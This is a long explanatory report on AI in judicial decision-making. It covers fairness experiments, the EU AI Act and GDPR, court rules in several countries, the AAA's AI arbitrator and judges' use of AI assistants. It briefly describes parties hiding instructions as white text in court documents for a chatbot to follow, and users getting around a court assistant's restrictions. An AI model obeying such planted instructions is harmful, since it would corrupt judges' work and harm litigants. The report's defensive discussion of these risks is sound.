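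The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether people could trace how much each factor had counted. At the algorithm's hearings, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The averages below come from the study's regression results.

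| Story | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The algorithm scored about 0.47 points lower overall. The gap appears to be larger in stories with higher stakes, but the differences in its size are small enough to be chance. People also rated the refund procedure as less fair than the one that led to 15 years in prison, so the scores may partly reflect whether they thought John deserved to lose.

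A hearing and a traceable decision each raised the ratings by about 0.3 points. The second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a slightly larger gap of 0.58 and similar benefits from hearings and traceable decisions. People saw some value in a hearing even before an algorithm, and an algorithm that offered both a hearing and a traceable decision scored about as well as a human who offered neither.

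Chen and her co-authors then estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. Whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective explained 12%, and whether he had a chance to speak only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the researchers couldn't verify, and they leave about 30% of the gap unexplained. Still, they suggest that many people who call an AI judge unfair mainly doubt that it will get the answer right, even after reading that it is very accurate. Their objection could fade as AI gets a better record.

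These experiments took place before ChatGPT and didn't include a human who uses AI. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) included one in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. They showed 7,651 participants decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Adding the human reviewer eliminated the fairness gap, even when the review was minimal. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, an experiment with 264 people. Participants rated AI decisions as significantly less fair than human ones, but joint decisions as about equally fair.

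Human review closed the fairness gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice for a seminar on the study, adds that the gap between robot and human courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. One possible explanation is that people who trust human judges less are less reassured when one checks the algorithm.

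These results fit the economists' forecast because they suggest that the public would accept AI in court as long as a judge kept the final say. But they also suggest that public pressure may not make the supervision real, since a judge who has to approve 60 drafts a day might satisfy the public almost as well as one who reads every file. Chen and colleagues call this danger *human-washing*, in which a nominal human reviewer makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

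Institutions tend to insist on human judges more firmly than the public did in these experiments. Everyone who advised the Victorian Law Reform Commission on whether AI should make judicial decisions, including courts, lawyers' groups and legal aid services, wanted to prohibit it. Many of them know courts well, but some also have jobs or authority to protect, so their agreement is weak evidence of what litigants want.

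### What people choose

John Smith's raters could prefer a human judge without waiting a year for one or paying a lawyer, as litigants often must. The laboratory game with fines comes a little closer to a real choice, because players who had held back money could decide whether a computer or a person would fine them. They tended to choose the computer when they had held back a lot and didn't know how severe the fine would be, perhaps because they expected a person to be angry. But the computer was neither faster nor cheaper, so the game can't show how much human judgment people would give up to save time or money.

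Private arbitration could show whether people want a human judge, since the parties can agree on who decides. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI arbitration platform, and Posner said in his lecture that such systems promise much faster and cheaper rulings. Volokh expects businesses to be early customers because they care more about time and money than about empathy. He suggests that consumer and business groups could first agree on test cases and the results a fair arbitrator should reach.

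But people don't always prefer the terms they sign. In the camera story, John had to go to arbitration because the shop's terms of sale required it. If a shop switched to an AI arbitrator, its customers would appear to have chosen AI, though most would never have read the clause.

A small-claims court could test the demand for human judgment by letting each claimant choose between an AI ruling next week and a judge's ruling in ten months, then varying the wait. If most claimants chose the judge despite a long wait, that would be much better evidence of this demand than a fairness rating. If nearly everyone chose the AI, the court would know that people valued a faster ruling more than a human hearing. Defendants would also need a say, because people who owe money may be happy to wait.

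### A parking fine, a custody dispute and a prison sentence

Suppose a driver contests a $60 parking fine because a tree hid the sign. A photograph may settle it, and a human hearing would probably cost more than the fine. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* describes a tiered system in which AI decides minor claims and the loser can appeal to a human. Such a system would fit cases like this one. On appeal, a human could still show mercy, for example to a driver who parked illegally while rushing a child to hospital.

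Independence matters here even though each fine is only $60. If drivers contest 100,000 fines a year and an update raises the share that the system upholds from 60% to 65%, another 5,000 drivers pay and the city gains $300,000. Few of them will appeal such a small fine, so regular testing by an outside body would protect them better than a right to appeal.

A custody dispute is much harder to hand to AI. The law usually requires the court to do what is best for the child, and there may be no correct answer against which to check a decision. The parent who loses may have to cooperate with the other for years, so it matters a great deal that he believes someone understood his side. Role reversal is less helpful here because, although many judges are parents, a judge who went through a bitter divorce may be less fair as a result.

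Delay is also especially harmful in these cases. For a nine-year-old, two years is more than a fifth of her life, and the temporary arrangement may become the only one she remembers. If no judge is available for that long, a quick AI ruling that lasts until a judge can hear the case could be better than leaving the parents to settle the dispute themselves. The parents' consent would make such a ruling more legitimate, although the child has no real say.

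The arguments from mercy and role reversal are strongest when the state sends someone to prison. In John Smith's manslaughter case, the judge can choose any sentence from 5 to 15 years. The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that we should compare AI sentencing with what courts actually do, not with an ideal they have never achieved. If one judge would give John 6 years and another 14, a system that always gives 10 is at least consistent. But 10 years could be too long every time, and *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing*, a chapter in the same book as Chiao's, replies that we can't tell whether a change is an improvement without knowing what ideal we are aiming for.

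As a compromise, an AI system could set the maximum sentence in each case, and the judge could only reduce it. This would protect John from an unusually harsh judge and leave mercy to a person. But judges might still show mercy only to defendants they found sympathetic, so the court would need to publish how often each judge reduced a sentence, and for whom.

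## What the law reserves for a person and what it leaves to machines

The IMF economists predict that societies won't let unsupervised AI make rulings. Existing law is the best evidence for testing that prediction, and it mostly supports it where a judge has to hear both sides and weigh evidence. The law allows more automation for simpler decisions. German courts have used computers to process orders for unpaid bills since the 1980s, and many countries send out speeding fines with little human involvement.

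### Court software under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. It classes others as "high-risk", and companies may sell AI systems for those uses only if they meet rules on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, includes AI meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also includes similar software for arbitrators.

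The Act's plainest statement about judges is in its preamble. Under Recital 61, AI may support judges but not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't impose a duty by itself, and no binding article of the Act repeats that statement. A government that wanted AI judges would probably face bigger obstacles in data protection law and its own constitution.

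Software on the list can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. It might do a narrow procedural task, prepare material for someone else's assessment, improve work a person has already finished, or flag departures from past decisions for a person to review. Software that profiles people can't use this exemption. The supplier first assesses whether its product qualifies and must document that assessment.

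Examples from the European Commission show where it would draw the line in a court.

| What the software does | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the file | Yes | It interprets the facts and applies the law to them |
| Drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders | Yes | The draft is too close to the decision |
| Analyses the facts and suggests how precedents apply | Yes | This is the core of a judge's work |
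| Searches past cases by keyword or area of law | No | It works as a search engine |
| Transcribes a hearing | No | It records without analysing |
| Assigns cases by workload and specialism | No | It doesn't affect the result of a case |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence | No | It organises material without evaluating it |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it leaves out | No | The judge has already done the work |

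The Commission would assess a product as a whole. A tool that only groups the facts of similar claims could be exempt, but not if the supplier also designed it to search for similar rulings and suggest text for the decision. Otherwise a supplier could divide a drafting system into harmless-looking parts to avoid the rules.

Leaving timelines to software seems too permissive, because choosing which events to include already involves a view of what matters. Suppose a homeowner says the new roof leaked from the first week and the builder says the leak began after a storm. If the software leaves one dated photograph out of its timeline, that omission could decide the case.

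For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to design the software so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to overlook what it leaves out. Another article requires the court to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum time per case. A court could buy software that meets every design rule and still give a judge eight minutes to review each draft, although a strict regulator might not consider that effective oversight.

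None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them so that technical standards would be ready first. Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties for court software now start on 2 December 2027.

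Even then, systems already on the market will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A court that installs a drafting tool in November 2027 and leaves it largely unchanged could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply.

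### When a score counts as the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also restricts automated decisions. Its Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their view and ask for a human to intervene. A separate directive sets a similar rule for the police and criminal courts.

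The word "solely" appears to leave a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee click "approve" on every result. The EU's Court of Justice made that loophole harder to use in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision.

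The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would have said it had decided nothing.

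Suppose an AI system recommends an outcome in 1,000 small claims and the judge follows 995 of them. A losing party could use *SCHUFA* to argue that the AI system had made the decision. The high rate of agreement wouldn't prove this, since a judge who reads every file will usually agree with an accurate system. It would help to know how long the judge spent on each case and whether she opened the evidence. *SCHUFA* was about credit, and it's unsettled how far its reasoning applies to a judge.

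The test in *SCHUFA* is how much the system's output determined the result, which is at least a better test than whether a person signed the order. The same test distinguishes a *supervised assistant* from *unsupervised AI*.

### Whether there is a right to a human judge

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, has almost the same wording. Neither treaty says that a tribunal's members must be human, presumably because nobody drafting them in the 1950s and 1960s imagined that they could be anything else.

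One argument that these texts require a human judge is that independence normally means protecting a person from pressure, for example by making judges hard to dismiss, and such protections make little sense for software. But a court might protect an AI system from outside influence in other ways, such as by controlling its updates.

The words "established by law" support a narrower argument that is harder to answer. If a legislature has given a case to a judge and the judge quietly lets a chatbot decide it, the tribunal established by law hasn't decided the case, even if the chatbot is more accurate than the judge. The argument wouldn't apply if a legislature openly created an AI court.

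Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, has described judges' concern that AI could end up "subverting the right to a trial by a human judge", according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission. That wording implies that people already have this right. Her July 2025 report on AI in judicial systems makes a milder recommendation, that judiciaries adopt guidelines on AI and that governments pay for the work. A rapporteur's report doesn't bind any country, but courts may cite it when they interpret treaties.

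Some national constitutions are more explicit. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges". The US Constitution lets federal judges keep their posts "during good Behaviour" and forbids Congress to cut their pay, and neither clause seems applicable to software. But these clauses don't cover the thousands of American hearing officers who decide benefit and compensation claims inside government agencies, so those agencies would face fewer constitutional obstacles than the courts to handing adjudication to AI.

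The right to a court also doesn't require a judge to make the first decision. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a case that began with a 60-mark traffic fine, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that officials may punish minor offences if the person can then take the matter to a proper court. The same reasoning seems to allow a machine to issue the fine.

### China, Brazil, Colombia and the United States

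China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that encourages courts to use AI at every stage of a case but forbids AI to decide in place of a judge. Judges may use AI output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for their rulings. The IMF forecast depends partly on current doubts about AI's accuracy, but the Chinese ban expressly applies however far the technology advances. The court could still change this policy.

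Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, adopted binding rules on AI in 2025. Judges may use AI for support but remain responsible for the final decision, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. The rules also bar courts from using systems that don't allow human review, or that predict from someone's personality or behaviour whether they will reoffend. Brazil has roughly 80 million pending cases, so it is a useful test of whether long queues will push countries toward unsupervised AI. So far, it has responded by adopting many AI assistants while still requiring a judge.

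In 2023, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, was deciding an appeal about whether an autistic boy's family had to pay fees for his treatment. He asked ChatGPT several legal questions and included the answers in his ruling. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court held that he hadn't violated the right to due process, because he had reached and justified his decision before consulting ChatGPT. The court distinguished this from letting AI replace a judge's own reasoning.

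Whether a judge decided the case before consulting a chatbot is a sensible test, but it is hard to apply because the ruling may look the same if the judge asked for the answer first and wrote the reasons afterwards. The Constitutional Court also required judges to be open about their use of AI, but this helps only if they comply.

The United States has no federal statute on rulings made by AI, so the limits come from constitutions, state law and individual court decisions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a sentencing judge may consider a commercial risk score but may not treat it as the deciding factor. This limit resembles the *SCHUFA* test, although the Wisconsin court trusted judges to apply it to their own decisions.

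In September 2026, California passed SB 574, a law on AI in legal work. An earlier version would have made judges disclose whether they or their staff had relied on generative AI in a ruling. Lawmakers dropped that duty and instead told the state's Judicial Council to revisit its existing standard (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). The final law forbids lawyers to delegate the practice of law to generative AI and arbitrators to delegate their decisions to it, but has no such ban for judges.

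On the same day, California's governor signed another law that prevents employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Lawmakers evidently also prefer human decisions in some jobs with much less formal responsibility than a judge's.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

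The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit organisation that runs private hearings, introduced an "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025. It handles construction disputes between two parties who submit documents and don't call witnesses. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) and its published description of the process, a case goes through these steps:

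1. The claimant files the case and pays $2,500. The other side has 10 business days to agree to the process.
2. The parties submit their arguments and evidence in three rounds of up to 10 business days each.
3. The AI system summarises the material, and both sides can correct the summaries.
4. The system analyses the main issues and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award.

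The system also picks the arbitrator who will review its work, though the AAA will replace that person if either party objects for a reason such as bias.

It is hard to tell how much of the decision the human arbitrator makes. Under the rules, the parties agree that the AI system will make "a preliminary decision". The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, a page for prospective users, says that the tool does not make decisions on its own and that users get "100% human judgment". Both descriptions could be accurate, but the parties never see the draft award or the analysis behind it, so a builder who loses can't find out whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

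The tool had not produced any awards by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to consent. The AAA's chief executive, Bridget McCormack, had told the Wall Street Journal that large numbers of requests to use it were coming in. Many people may be curious about an AI arbitrator but not ready to use one in their own dispute, or they may be ready when their opponent isn't.

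On its page, the AAA cites "early results" for time savings of 20% to 25% and cost savings of at least 35%. But Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) had already reported these figures as expected savings, months before Quinn Emanuel found that there were no awards. The AAA also estimated in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that cases would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a saving of 40% to 50%. Until the AAA publishes data from finished cases, these figures are best treated as forecasts.

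The rules also limit how much time AI can save, because drafting faster doesn't shorten the filing periods. These add up to 40 business days, or about eight weeks, if everyone uses all the time allowed.

A process without witnesses is a poor way to decide the builder's dispute over the leaking roof if the result depends on which witness to believe, even though a construction case with two parties otherwise seems a natural fit. The fee is about 6% of the builder's $40,000 claim but would be more than 60% of a $4,000 one, so the process offers little to people whose claims are too small for an ordinary court.

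According to Law360, the AAA started with such a narrow group of cases because they usually involve modest sums and standard contracts, and because it had about 1,400 past cases of this kind to train the system on. Few other kinds of dispute have a similar set of past cases.

Human review is especially important in arbitration because the loser can't appeal in the usual way. US federal law lets a court overturn an award if the arbitrator was biased, misbehaved or exceeded the powers the parties had granted, but generally not because the reasoning was wrong. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that he doubted an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. Another law professor, Amy Schmitz, questioned whether courts would enforce an award that no human had approved.

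US courts haven't settled whether an arbitrator may use AI to decide a case. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a customer accused an arbitrator of doing this with ChatGPT, but a federal court dismissed the challenge in December 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction.

On 22 April 2026, the Superior Court of Quebec overturned an award in which the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent sources. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the court found he had "delegated part of his decision-making power". According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, this seems to be the first time a court has annulled an award written by AI.

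Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator’s use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment* stresses that the problem was the arbitrator's reliance on invented authorities, not the use of AI as such. The ruling therefore does not ban AI drafting. If the chatbot had cited real cases, the parties might never have known he had used it.

Under California's new law, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). The AAA opposed the bill. The law firm Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from the January draft that arbitrations based in California could not use the AAA's tool.

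The final law may leave more room for AI. *SB 574* (2026), from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, summarises a June version that also barred arbitrators from delegating any task that could influence a decision. Lawmakers removed that clause, so the AAA could argue that its arbitrators delegate the analysis and drafting but still decide for themselves. An opponent would reply that the rules themselves describe the AI system's work as a preliminary decision. Horton also thinks a categorical state ban could conflict with federal arbitration law, which generally overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration agreements.

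### Payment orders, fines and Estonia's "robot judge"

Estonia's "robot judge," the most famous example of an AI judge, never existed. In March 2019, Eric Niiler reported in Wired (*Can AI Be a Fair Judge in Court? Estonia Thinks So*) that the country's justice ministry wanted one for small claims of up to €7,000. Other publications repeated the story for years. In February 2022, the ministry denied that it was developing such a system or had ever planned to. It said it was looking for ways to automate procedural steps in the courts, including steps in the payment order procedure.

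Courts can automate payment orders, but these involve very little judging. In Germany, a creditor fills in a standard form, which a computer can process. The court doesn't examine whether the debt exists, and tells the debtor so. The debtor then has two weeks to object and doesn't have to give reasons. An objection allows the dispute to go to an ordinary court. If the debtor does nothing, the creditor can get an enforceable order, which the debtor has another two weeks to contest. EU law has a similar procedure for cross-border debts and expressly lets courts automate the examination of applications.

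The procedure works because most people who receive these orders do owe the money. But some people don't reply because they are ill, away from home or unable to understand the letter, rather than because they accept the claim. If creditors filed a million claims, 2% were unfounded and half of the people named in those claims never replied, 10,000 people would have to pay money they didn't owe.

The EU AI Act probably doesn't cover the older software that issues payment orders, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. A language model that drafts a payment order for a judge to check is high-risk under the Act, while a conventional program that issues one without a judge may fall outside it. GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers both kinds of software.

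German law lets an agency issue a fully automated decision, such as a tax bill or a fine, only if legislation permits it and an official would have no discretion. Under this rule, a computer could calculate tax from a declared income but couldn't decide whether a taxpayer's hardship justified more time to pay.

England and Wales have extended the idea to criminal convictions. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 creates a procedure in which a defendant who pleads guilty online to certain minor offences, such as travelling without a ticket, can accept an automatic conviction and a fixed penalty without a magistrate looking at the case. The procedure is only for offences that don't carry a prison sentence, and a court can later set aside an unjust conviction.

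No court appears to have let a language model decide contested cases in 2026 without a person ruling on each one. Abu Dhabi's plan to lift restrictions automatically once a debtor has paid is about as close as a court has come.

### What the delegated decisions have in common

Low stakes, consent, fixed rules and a right to human appeal all make delegation easier to accept, but few schemes have all four.

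| Scheme | Low stakes | Consent | Fixed rules | A person's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA arbitrator | Usually | Both sides | No | Reviews and signs every award |
| German payment order | Not always | Only the debtor's silence | Yes | A judge can hear the case after an objection |
| Speeding fine from a camera | Yes | No | Yes | A court can hear a challenge |
| English online conviction | Yes | The defendant opts in | Yes | A court can set it aside |

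In every scheme where no person decides the individual case, the software follows fixed rules and the person affected can still get a human decision. Neither low stakes nor consent is essential to such a scheme, since German payment orders have no upper limit and nobody agrees to receive a speeding fine. The AAA's tool, which handles less mechanical questions and offers almost no appeal, has a human review every award before it is issued.

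The same division appears outside the courts. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms can use software to remove a post, but they can't rely solely on automation to resolve the user's complaint about the removal.

Fixed rules were once a technical necessity as well as a legal safeguard, because older software could only apply fixed rules. A language model can draft an answer to a question about hardship or a child's best interests, so if governments keep reserving such questions for people, they will be doing so by choice, as the IMF economists predict. Governments could also make more decisions suitable for software by replacing discretion with fixed amounts, as legislators have done for minor fines.

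Fixed rules and a right of appeal can still fail badly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ended in 2019, calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year, although benefits depended on actual earnings each fortnight. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have been overpaid. In 2021, the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The debts averaged about A$4,000 per person, and many people paid without appealing.

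Some people appealed and won. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal found that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The government didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, where a decision would have been public and applied more widely. It kept using the same calculation for everyone else for another two years.

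## How judges use AI as an assistant

Where the law requires a judge to make the ruling, courts must still decide how much of the work leading up to it AI may do. A judge could use AI to fix the grammar of a finished judgment or to write the whole draft, and would sign the order either way. Courts disagree about where to set the limit between these extremes, and many judges have barely started using AI.

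### What US federal judges report

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of US federal judges in December 2025. They emailed 502 of the 1,738 bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges then serving, and 112 replied. Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

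Legal research was the most common use (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only 1.8% used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases. The same share, two judges out of 110, ticked "make decisions", and it's unclear whether they meant rulings or something minor such as scheduling. Judges used the AI features of legal databases more than general chatbots; 38.4% had used Westlaw's AI research tools and 28.6% had used ChatGPT.

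The share of judges who report using AI depends on how the question is worded. When Jaitley and colleagues asked about tasks instead of named products, 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of these judges had just reported using at least one of the listed tools, including three who did so weekly. Some judges may not count getting an AI answer in a familiar database as using AI.

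Judges set different rules for their own staff. A third permit AI in chambers, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it, and 24.1% have no official policy. Judges who chose opposite labels may still have much the same rule in practice. One who chose "formally prohibited" lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research, while one who chose "permitted and encouraged" forbids using AI to generate the content of orders or opinions.

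For a sample of this size, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, but that assumes the judges who replied resemble the 390 who didn't. The share of the full sample who had used AI at work would be 14% if none of those 390 had, and 91% if all of them had, compared with 61.6% among the judges who replied. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who dislike AI, or who would rather not admit using it, may well have ignored the email.

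Only six appeals judges answered the survey, which gives a margin of error of about 39 points, so it provides almost no evidence about appeals courts, whose opinions bind other judges. The survey also left out state judges, who make up most of the American judiciary. Judges had to answer on behalf of their staff, though some admitted that they didn't know what their clerks were doing.

### Where courts draw the line

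Quebec has some of the strictest rules. On 4 September 2026, the heads of four courts there issued joint guidelines that treat judging as an exclusively human act. Judges may not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, weighing evidence, deciding outcomes or drafting any part of their reasons, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026). They may use it to revise or translate their own text, to find information, and to summarise a document without interpreting it.

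Even the permitted uses are limited. The Canadian Press (2026) reports that judges should not give AI tools their draft judgments or their notes on ongoing cases, so they shouldn't use AI to revise their most important writing. When in doubt, they should not use it at all.

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law easier to use, accepts the ban on delegating decisions but calls the line around summaries unworkable. He told Canadian Lawyer that it wastes AI's strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies. The line is also hard to maintain because a summary, like a timeline, depends on a view of what matters.

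The four courts have reason to be cautious because none of them has deployed an authorised, secure AI tool. The *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial at one of them, the Superior Court of Québec, where 22 volunteer judges tested nine specialised assistants from December 2025 to March 2026. The court configured the assistants to refuse to draft judgments, help with decisions, interpret legal texts or summarise long ones.

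Judges mostly used the assistants for writing and translation. The writing assistant accounted for 479 of the 893 sessions, and the translator for another 154. Six of the 19 judges who answered the final survey nevertheless reported using the assistants to summarise texts or documents. Those texts may have been short enough to be allowed, but the court acknowledges that a determined user can get around its built-in restrictions.

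England and Wales rely more on the judge's own checking. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges may use AI to summarise large bodies of text, but they "must always read the underlying documents". The guidance discourages using AI for legal analysis, or for research that a judge can't verify independently. It also warns that a party may hide instructions in a document as white text on a white page, which a human reader can't see but a chatbot may follow.

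The judiciary added a position statement in October 2026. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use, and may use only approved tools with web access disabled. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The word "displace" leaves room for argument, because a judge who decides a case and then has software write up the reasons could say that the software did not displace any of these.

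In guidelines for courts published in December 2025, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, also recommended that AI assist judges and not replace them. The guidelines aren't binding, and this principle is general enough to fit both the Quebec rules and much looser ones.

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, an AI tool that can condense hundreds of pages of filings and draw on samples of a judge's writing, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). Six civil judges and their research attorneys use it for research, summaries and help drafting tentative (provisional) rulings.

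LAist's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* reports that the court's contract, worth about $314,000, also provides for tests in criminal, family and probate cases. The contract covers motions to suppress evidence, which can decide whether a prosecution succeeds. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, called the tool's use on these motions his greatest concern. The court's executive officer said the court would not extend the tool beyond civil cases until it had shown that the tool worked there.

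| Task | Quebec guidelines | England and Wales | Los Angeles pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising documents | Yes, if purely descriptive | Yes, but the judge must read the originals | Yes |
| Legal research | Finding information only | Discouraged unless the judge can verify it | Yes |
| Legal analysis | No | Discouraged | Yes |
| Drafting reasons | No | Only if AI doesn't displace the judge's reasoning | Yes, in tentative rulings |
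| Choosing the outcome | No | No | No |

All three leave the outcome to the judge, as the IMF economists predict. But a Los Angeles judge can start from an AI draft that already contains an outcome, whereas a Quebec judge has to start from a blank page. The English advice on research also seems at odds with the American survey, in which research was judges' main use of AI. This may be partly because the English guidance is mostly about public chatbots, while American judges prefer tools that search a legal database.

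### One motion from filing to order

*VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a British tax case in the First-tier Tribunal, is a rare public example of a judge using AI on a motion. Taxpayers with offshore trusts were disputing about £15 million in tax and asked the tribunal to order HMRC, the tax authority, to hand over more documents. The judge, Christopher McNall, used AI to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, checked them, and did his legal research without AI.

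McNall thought the request suited AI because he could decide it on paper, without hearing evidence or judging anyone's honesty (Legal Futures, *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*). He ordered HMRC to provide most of the documents but not its confidential correspondence with foreign tax authorities (Singh, 2025, *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose documents to taxpayers in offshore trust case*). He then described his use of AI in a postscript.

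The postscript is useful, but it can't show the parties what the summaries left out or what McNall corrected. A made-up motion in the builder's lawsuit over the leaking roof can fill in those steps. Suppose the builder asks the court to make the homeowner hand over a surveyor's report, her messages to a second roofer, and two years of bank statements. She objects to all three requests. A careful judge might proceed like this:

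1. The judge reads the motion, the reply and the attached letters, about 40 pages in all.
2. She confirms that she may share them with the court's approved tool, checks them for hidden text, and uploads them. She leaves out the rest of the file.
3. She asks for each side's position on each request, with a page reference for every statement. The tool returns a one-page table.
4. She compares the table with the pages. It omits a letter in which the homeowner offered to share the report's conclusions but not its photographs.
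5. She looks up the disclosure rule in an official source and reads the cases that the parties cite.
6. She writes down her decision before asking for a draft. The homeowner must hand over the whole report and any messages about the roof, but not the bank statements, which are irrelevant to whether it leaked.
7. The tool turns her note into a draft order. The draft covers all the messages to the second roofer and not only those about the roof, so she corrects it.
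8. The court stores the uploaded documents, her instructions, the tool's answers, her note and the name and version of the tool. The order tells the parties what the tool did.

A judge can't find the omission in the fourth step by rereading the table, because every statement in the table is true. She notices it only because she has read the letter. The mistake in the draft order is easier to catch because she can compare the order with her own note.

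Justice Peter Lauwers of Ontario's Court of Appeal wants judges to do their own research before turning to AI. He pointed to studies suggesting that people who start with AI understand a problem poorly, while those who use it to test their own research produce better work, according to Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* (2026). One federal judge in the American survey similarly suggested having AI propose other legal conclusions after chambers had reached an answer.

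The Los Angeles tool makes it easy for a judge to start from an AI draft before forming a view of the case. A judge can upload the case materials and get back research, analysis, a draft and a citation check, according to a company announcement reposted by Film Television Auditions. One judge of that court, speaking anonymously to reporters, feared that colleagues would use such a draft as their reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis".

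Under Quebec's guidelines, the judge in the builder's case would have to stop using the tool well before the draft order. Her written decision counts as a note on an ongoing case, so she couldn't give it to the tool. She also couldn't upload the parties' documents unless she had verified that they contained no hidden instructions, and Canadian Lawyer reports that the guidelines don't explain how to do that.

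Few courts would require the last step, disclosing the use of AI. Judges in England and Wales don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment, so McNall's postscript went further than the guidance requires. In Los Angeles, the court's policy requires disclosure only if AI wrote the entire document. A judge who changed one sentence of an AI draft would apparently have nothing to disclose, which makes the rule close to useless. The court also refused to tell reporters whether litigants knew it was testing the tool on their cases. A spokesperson said the court used only motions that judges had already decided, though the contract also allows pending ones.

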